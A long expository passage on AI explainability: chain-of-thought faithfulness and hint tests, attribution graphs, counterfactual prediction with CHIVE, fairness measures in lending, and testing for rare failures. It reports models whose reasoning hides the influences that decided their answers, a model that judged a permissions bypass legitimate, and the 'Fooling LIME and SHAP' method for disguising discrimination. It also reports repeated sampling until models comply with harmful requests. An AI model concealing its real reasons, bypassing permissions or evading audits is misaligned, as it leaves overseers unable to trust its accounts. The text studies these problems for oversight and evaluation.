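Suppose someone checks an assistant's answers by reading its reasoning. An improper influence decides 10% of the answers, and the reasoning mentions the influence in 75% of those cases and never mentions one that had no effect. Of every 1,000 answers, 925 come with reasoning that mentions no improper influence, but such an influence decided 25 of those, or 2.7%. If the reasoning mentions the influence only 25% of the time, the figure is 7.7%. Reasoning that mentions no improper influence is therefore some evidence that none decided the answer, but it may be weak evidence, and nobody knows whether rates measured with planted hints hold for the influences that occur in ordinary use.

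### Incomplete reasons and wrong ones

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a network, and leaving out the hint does not make the rest of the text false. For some of the models they studied, more than half of the passages that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Their objection to the definition is fair, but an accurate account that omits an improper influence is still no use to someone who wants to know whether that influence decided the answer.

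A better reason to think that hint tests underrate written reasoning is that a hint gives the model the answer, so the tests examine models when they least need to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A plan that takes many steps to work out should therefore be more likely to appear in the text.

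People who see only the final answer learn much less. Using a rough keyword test, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, though final answers normally leave out most of the working.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous.

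### Tracing the computation behind one word

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a model produced one token (a word or part of a word) in response to one prompt. Such a graph is hard to draw using the network's own neurons, because a single neuron usually plays many unrelated roles. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead draw it for a more readable substitute called a replacement model. Its internal units, called features, often correspond to a concept such as "Texas". "Features" here does not mean parts of the input. They build a graph in four steps.

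1. Train the features to imitate the neurons. Each feature reads the network's internal state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and later ones. Training brings the features' combined output *ŷ* as close as possible to the neurons' output *y*, with a penalty on activity so that few features are active at once.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. At each point, add an error term *e* = *y* − *ŷ* for whatever the features miss. Copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word.
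3. Calculate the links. With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming links.
4. Delete the nodes and links that contribute little to the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

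The error terms guarantee that the replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, however badly its features fit. Without the error terms and the copied attention, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. An error term feeds into other nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it.

A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing that model's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the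 model answered "Sacramento".

They also used graphs to check written reasoning. In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which, according to the graph, it got by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or "5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach that one. However, the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, and the graph did not show why the model used the user's answer.

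Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One common cause of failure is that the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The method would have the same difficulty with the multiple-choice questions in most hint tests.

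Responses to unusual inputs are also harder to explain with these methods. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused. Anyone assessing a model's safety would particularly want explanations of its responses to such inputs. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if a search with these methods found no problem, that would be only very modest evidence that the model is not dangerous.

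### Judging explanations by prediction

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call for standard ways to evaluate claims about mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the effect of editing the prompt. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), published in August 2026, finds odd behaviour and investigates it automatically.

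1. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. Opus then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. CHIVE collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker investigations.

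In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. With "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57% of the time. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. The explanation was that Gemma relied too much on parameter names that suggest a range.

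Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results rather than treating such explanations as correct, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and drop anything in between. After they removed vague, unrepeatable and muddled cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

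They then asked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read each transcript and estimate the probability that the claim was true. In further runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features. All three had been useful in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. They did not let Opus change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself.

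Each score below is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
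| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target or when Opus could use them more often. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use them and found none.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. They also misled Opus in one case, where Gemma had to look up a channel on the video-streaming site Twitch and entered "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because xqc is a famous streamer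 and the descriptions were about famous streamers, Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

This is strong evidence, but only about three tools and one kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, which contain links between features, and they suggest that finding causes may require access to a model's weights or circuits. The behaviours they tested were also fairly simple, and anyone who can query the model can learn the effect of an edit by making it.

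Companies use these tools mainly where no such check is available. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a summary on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as no more than "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with known answers.

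### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts, each with a claim about an edit, and trained them to answer yes or no. On new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score.

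The improvement carried over to hints, although the training data contained no hint tests. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the model had to say whether its own verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of the cases where it would not. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict would change.

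Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models therefore do not seem to have learned to introspect.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. Before training, their explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had found that models' explanations do help with prediction, but it studied decisions about structured data, such as patients' test results, instead of odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. The choice of predictor also matters. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*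 (2026) avoids the strongest predictors because they already do well without the reasoning, which leaves less room for improvement.

### What one explanation implies about the next prompt

A faithful explanation of one answer lets us predict how the answer will change if the cause it names changes. If the assistant recommended a dose because of a leaflet the user pasted in, changing the dose in the leaflet should change the recommendation. The randomNum explanation likewise implies that giving the parameters neutral names will remove the mistake from that script. It does not show that Gemma makes the same mistake with every function whose parameters are called "max" and "min".

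One CHIVE investigation did support a broader conclusion, because it tested additional prompts. A model converting code to MATLAB, a programming language, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. Opus tried other MATLAB prompts and found the same behavior, which never appeared with R or JavaScript.

Internal traces are just as local. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model for a single prompt to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve, so the features traced in one prompt might not be behind the same word in another.

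A developer who thinks an explanation holds more widely can turn it into a rule, such as "Gemma describes ranges correctly when the parameters have neutral names". The developer can then test the rule as an average-case claim on a random sample of the functions that users submit.

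## Can an explanation show whether a model is biased?

Whether a model is biased against a group depends on its decisions about many people, not on the reason for any one decision. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the bank, and the loan-scoring model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.70. US agencies that enforce employment law use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Analysts often apply it to lending too.

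The bank can send each of the 580 rejected applicants in group B a letter giving a plausible reason, such as a low income or a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted. All of these reasons may be faithful, and the 400 rejected applicants in group A get the same kinds of reasons. Someone who reads all 980 letters still cannot calculate each group's approval rate, because the letters do not record the applicant's group and the bank does not write letters explaining its approvals.

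The number of decisions also matters. If only 50 people from each group had applied and the model had approved 30 from one group and 21 from the other, the ratio would be the same. But a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time even if both groups had the same chance of approval. With 1,000 applicants from each group, chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

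Direct discrimination is an exception. If the model takes sex as an input, and changing "female" to "male" on one application turns a refusal into an approval, that single case proves sex affected the decision. But US law bars lenders from considering sex or race, so bias is more likely to enter through proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with group membership. Postcode is one example where neighbourhoods are segregated.

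### Three measures of fairness

A gap in approval rates is only one possible definition of bias. Three measures are common.

- Demographic parity means that the model approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates mean that the model wrongly refuses the same share of each group's good borrowers, and wrongly approves the same share of each group's bad ones.
- Calibration, applied to groups, means that the same output implies the same chance of repayment in each group.

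Suppose that in both groups 90% of the people the model approves will repay, and 20% of the people it refuses would have repaid. The results for 1,000 applicants from each group are then as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 620 | 494 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 20% | 20% |
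| Share of good borrowers wrongly refused | 12.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of bad borrowers wrongly approved | 15.8% | 8.3% |

This model is calibrated, but it fails the other two tests. A good borrower from group B is almost twice as likely to be refused as a good borrower from group A. The bank can correctly reply that an approval or a refusal means the same thing for both groups.

The conflict comes from the base rates, which are the shares of each group who would repay (62% and 49.4%). Let *r* be a group's base rate, and suppose the model approves a share *a* of the good borrowers and a share *b* of the bad ones. Then

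approval rate = *ar* + *b*(1 − *r*), and share of approved applicants who repay = *ar* / (*ar* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

Equal error rates mean that *a* and *b* are the same for both groups. If *r* differs between the groups, their approval rates can match only when *a* = *b*, which means the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Equal error rates are also incompatible with calibration when *r* differs, unless the model predicts repayment perfectly. Demographic parity and calibration conflict too, because a group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused applicants, weighted by the share of applicants in each category. Calibration makes those repayment rates match across the groups and demographic parity makes the shares match, so satisfying both would require equal base rates.

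No explanation of individual refusals can resolve this, because people have to decide which inequality matters most. Demographic parity can be calculated from the decisions and each applicant's group, but the other two measures also require outcomes. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate their outcomes.

### Hiding discrimination from an explanation method

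A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that discriminates while its explanations look innocent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. Both methods work by running the model on altered copies of an input, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier to recognise them and built a model *e* with two parts:

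*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and ψ(*x*) if *x* looks like an altered copy.

Here *f* decides by race or sex alone, while ψ uses only a harmless feature. *f* makes the decisions about real people, but the explanation mostly describes ψ.

They tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. When the disguise used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first, instead of race or sex, in every held-out case in the first two datasets and in 91% of cases in the third. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for an irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed the sensitive attribute from first place in 67% to 100% of cases. The disguised model also matched *f* on only 75% to 91% of real cases, whereas the version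 built to fool LIME matched it on all of them.

The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive and a reliable way to detect altered copies, so it is weak evidence of how often explanations mislead by accident. It is, however, a concrete example of the concealment von Luxburg warned about. An auditor who compared the outcomes of real cases would catch this model immediately, because it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else. Invented test cases would be less reliable, because the model might detect them as it does altered copies.

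*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so comparing methods offers some protection. Conditional Shapley credits should also resist the attack in principle, because they depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs. However, they can credit a proxy that the model never uses.

### Finding where a gap comes from

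Approval rates show that a gap exists, but not which input produces it. An analyst who has many explanations and knows each applicant's group can use them to help find that input. Suppose the loan-scoring model uses postcode as well as income. The average output across all 2,000 applicants is 0.51, so the average Shapley credits in each group add up to that group's average output minus 0.51.

| | Average credit, group A | Average credit, group B | Contribution to the gap |
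|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +0.06 | −0.06 | 12 points |
| Income | +0.03 | −0.03 | 6 points |
| Total | +0.09 | −0.09 | 18 points |

In this invented case, which uses interventional credits, two-thirds of the gap comes through postcode.

The table does not show whether the use of postcode is justified. Postcode might predict default well even among people with the same income, or it might mostly stand in for group membership. The bank can find out more by retraining the model without postcode and measuring accuracy and approval rates again. If accuracy barely falls and the gap in approval rates shrinks, the bank has a fairer model that works almost as well. If the gap stays the same, the new model may be using another proxy.

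### The Apple Card complaints

A well-known dispute about bias in a credit algorithm began in November 2019. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and he blamed it on sex discrimination by a "black box". A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience.

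The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York using regression, which can compare applicants while holding their other characteristics equal. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. It did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

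The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained. In each case the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments, and none was unlawful. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. Sometimes only one of them was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. A couple could not have learned about these differences from the approval statistics.

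Cickovic and Serafino use the case to illustrate the weakness of attribution methods, because women appeared to receive lower limits than men with similar profiles. The regulator's analysis does not support that description. The case better illustrates how the two kinds of evidence serve different purposes. The individual reasons explained why two spouses got different limits, and the regression tested whether women in general got lower limits than similar men.

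However, the regression compared people with the same credit characteristics. If husbands are more often the spouse named on the mortgage, a lender that rewards mortgage history will favour men, but that difference will not appear as discrimination in this analysis. The Department acknowledged that lenders may lawfully use credit history even though it can carry past discrimination forward. For example, payday lenders do not typically report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports, so these loans can lower a borrower's credit score but rarely raise it. The Apple Card finding therefore applies to applicants with similar credit records and does not establish demographic parity.

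### Bias in language models' decisions

Lenders and employers can now ask a language model for a decision and the reasons for it. Researchers test for bias by changing one detail in an application, and can then check whether the model's reasons mention that detail.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used 8,373 US mortgage applications that lenders had turned down in 2023. All came from neighbourhoods with a high share of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The researchers gave each application to four small open models twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's details stayed the same. The models had to approve or deny the loan and, if they denied it, choose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report.

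Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which is an easier cue to pick up than a postcode alone.

None of the nine standard reasons refers to the neighbourhood, so the models could have indicated its influence only by choosing "other". Mistral-7B's reasons still revealed a disparity. Its decisions hardly changed with the neighbourhood, but for applications it denied in both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the original version in 12 of 15 comparisons between groups within a state. An audit of approvals alone would have found almost nothing wrong with this model, even though applicants given more reasons have more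 to put right before they apply again. The disparity became visible only when the researchers compared thousands of explanations by group.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. One instruction stated that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision or the reasons. Across the models, such instructions increased the disparity in the use of "other", the hardest reason for an applicant to contest.

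Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to mention what influenced their decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases that this reasoning leaves out, testing seven models on three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions). The system it used does not need a list of suspected biases.

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions, such as gender or the formality of the writing.
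2. For each attribute, a language model edits the applications to produce one version that emphasises it and another that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The system reports a hidden bias if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

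One of the biases was in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which favored loan applicants from minority religions. In 2,500 synthetic applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look normal to someone who hadn't read the other.

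Most of the hidden biases in hiring were shifts of 3 to 5 points, usually in favour of women or of applicants whose names suggested that they were Black. The system also found that QwQ-32B had a 4-point bias towards Spanish speakers, which nobody had specified in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias", and this one would be reasonable for some jobs. Some of their results are more favourable to written reasoning. In 83% of the combinations of model and attribute where they reported no hidden bias, this was because the reasoning cited the attribute. About a third of the biases they reported have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real.

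Other studies have also found that reasoning is an unreliable guide to bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 types of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that models inferred applicants' demographics from cues such as which college they attended, and that the resulting bias did not show in the reasoning. Instructions to be fair had worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic detail. Altering the internal activity associated with race and gender worked better, usually bringing the gap between groups below one percentage point. Even with access to the model's internals, the researchers had to measure outcomes to know that they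 had reduced the bias.

Results for one model and task do not carry over to others. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent each model 24,024 pairs of résumés, one from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant. Four models released between February and April 2026 favoured Black applicants by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, though for GPT-5.4-mini the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or about 7%, favouring the White applicant in 871 and the Black applicant in 904. Some of these differences may be random, but any caused by race would almost cancel out in the average. A model can therefore come very close to demographic parity while race still changes the result for some individuals, who would need an explanation of their own case to find out.

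### What the law requires

Some laws entitle a person to reasons for a decision, while others concern a system's effects on groups or how its developers build and test it.

| Duty | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: notice of refusal | Specific reasons for refusing credit to this applicant | In force |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in case C-203/22 | An intelligible account of how an automated decision used this person's data | In force |
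| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision about this person, and of the decision's main elements | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but perhaps without practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: disparate impact | No neutral policy that harms a protected group without a business justification | Removed from the federal regulation on 21 July 2026; lawsuits filed |
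| US Fair Housing Act and some state laws: disparate impact | A similar duty for home loans, and for whatever else a state covers | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Checks of the data for bias; appropriate accuracy and robustness | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

The New York State Department of Financial Services points out that the American right to reasons covers refusals of credit but not the terms of credit that a lender grants. A woman with a low limit on her Apple Card therefore had no right to an explanation.

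The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might comply by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which a court can check. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must disclose it to the court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

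The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, which left the status of Article 86 unclear. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August, and Article 86 is not among those postponed. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment. If a loan applicant invoked Article 86 today, the bank would probably argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules apply, unless their design changes significantly, with special rules for public authorities, so a bank could keep an older loan-scoring model exempt for years.

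Articles 10 and 15 are postponed to the same date. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither sets a maximum gap in approval rates or specifies which measure of fairness to use. An analyst needs to know who belongs to which group to compare them, but European law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity and religion. A new Article 4a, which already applies, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting it afterwards.

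In the US, the duty about group effects has weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's "effects test" for disparate impact dated from 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. In April 2026 the bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The same page still lists notices of refusal among the subjects the regulation covers. In May the bureau also stopped requiring lenders to report why they deny small-business loans, which will make studies like the mortgage audit harder to carry out for those loans.

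The courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on 29 October, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second challenge. KPMG (2026) reports that the bureau itself notes that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws remain unchanged. New Jersey adopted its own detailed disparate-impact rule, which covers home lending, in December 2025. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's objection that the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the association's suit by early September 2026.

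For now, a US bank that makes only personal loans must give the 580 unsuccessful applicants in group B specific reasons for its decision, but Regulation B no longer requires it to justify the ratio of 0.70. Unless a state law applies, the bank could meet its duty to give reasons without calculating that ratio.

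## How much can testing show about rare and unexpected failures?

Testing is the most direct way to support an average-case claim. A tester draws inputs at random from the input distribution, runs the model on each one and counts the failures. If failures are common, a few hundred tests give a good estimate of their rate. If they are rare, the tester will most likely see none and then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

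### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of inputs and the tests are independent. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

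Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would show no failures, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
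| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A million queries a day is a small number by comparison.

The chance that random testing will find the loan-scoring model's refusal of everyone aged 61 depends on how many applicants the flaw affects. If it affects 1% of them, 300 random applications will expose it 95% of the time. If it affects one in a million, 10,000 random applications will miss it 99% of the time.

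The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 100 prompts and rephrases each one 100 times, the 10,000 results are not independent, and in the worst case they count as only 100 tests and give a bound of 3%. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Developers usually fix a failure and run the tests again, but they designed the fix to pass those tests, so they need a fresh sample and can't count the earlier results.

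Somebody also has to check every output. At two minutes each, three million conversations would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. Developers therefore use another language model as a judge. If the judge overlooks a random 20% of failures, the bound rises only to 3.75/*n*. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

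### Why testing alone cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must fail less often than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

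Redundancy does not solve the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli argued that showing independence would take as much testing as before.

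Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. By the same reasoning, 10,000 conversations without a failure justify only even odds that the next 10,000 will also have none.

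Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs another kind of evidence, such as how the engineers designed the software. There is less of this evidence for a trained model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

In other ways, testers of AI models have an easier job. They can run millions of short prompts in parallel, and many AI failures are much less serious than a plane crash, so a failure rate of one in a million may be good enough. Testing for a rate that low is practical for a chatbot's answers, but much less so for an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, when each task takes hours.

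### Making rare failures more common

A tester can get more from each test by deliberately making failures more frequent and then correcting for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*z*) be the probability of case *z* in normal use, and draw cases instead from a distribution *q* that favours failures. Then

failure rate = average over cases from *q* of [ *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*) ] × fail(*z*),

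where fail(*z*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000. In 500 tries there will be about 250 of them, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, which is one in 10,000. With 500 tries of the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

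*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this idea to inputs. Wu and Hilton fed random text of various kinds, such as English words or computer code, to very small language models with one to four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular next token, which happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

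One group of methods used importance sampling, which favoured input tokens that made the rare output more likely. The other used extrapolation. In the main version of extrapolation, Wu and Hilton recorded the network's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns *n* real records into *n*² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the real ones did. But it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

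Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both outperformed plain sampling. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the failure, which is at least as hard as searching for an attack. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding such inputs. Other researchers hope to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's structure, without sampling.

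Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to realistic models and to a different source of randomness. A language model picks words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing bank details, without any special wording to get past the safeguards.

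| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer, taking only the model's likeliest wording | Requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
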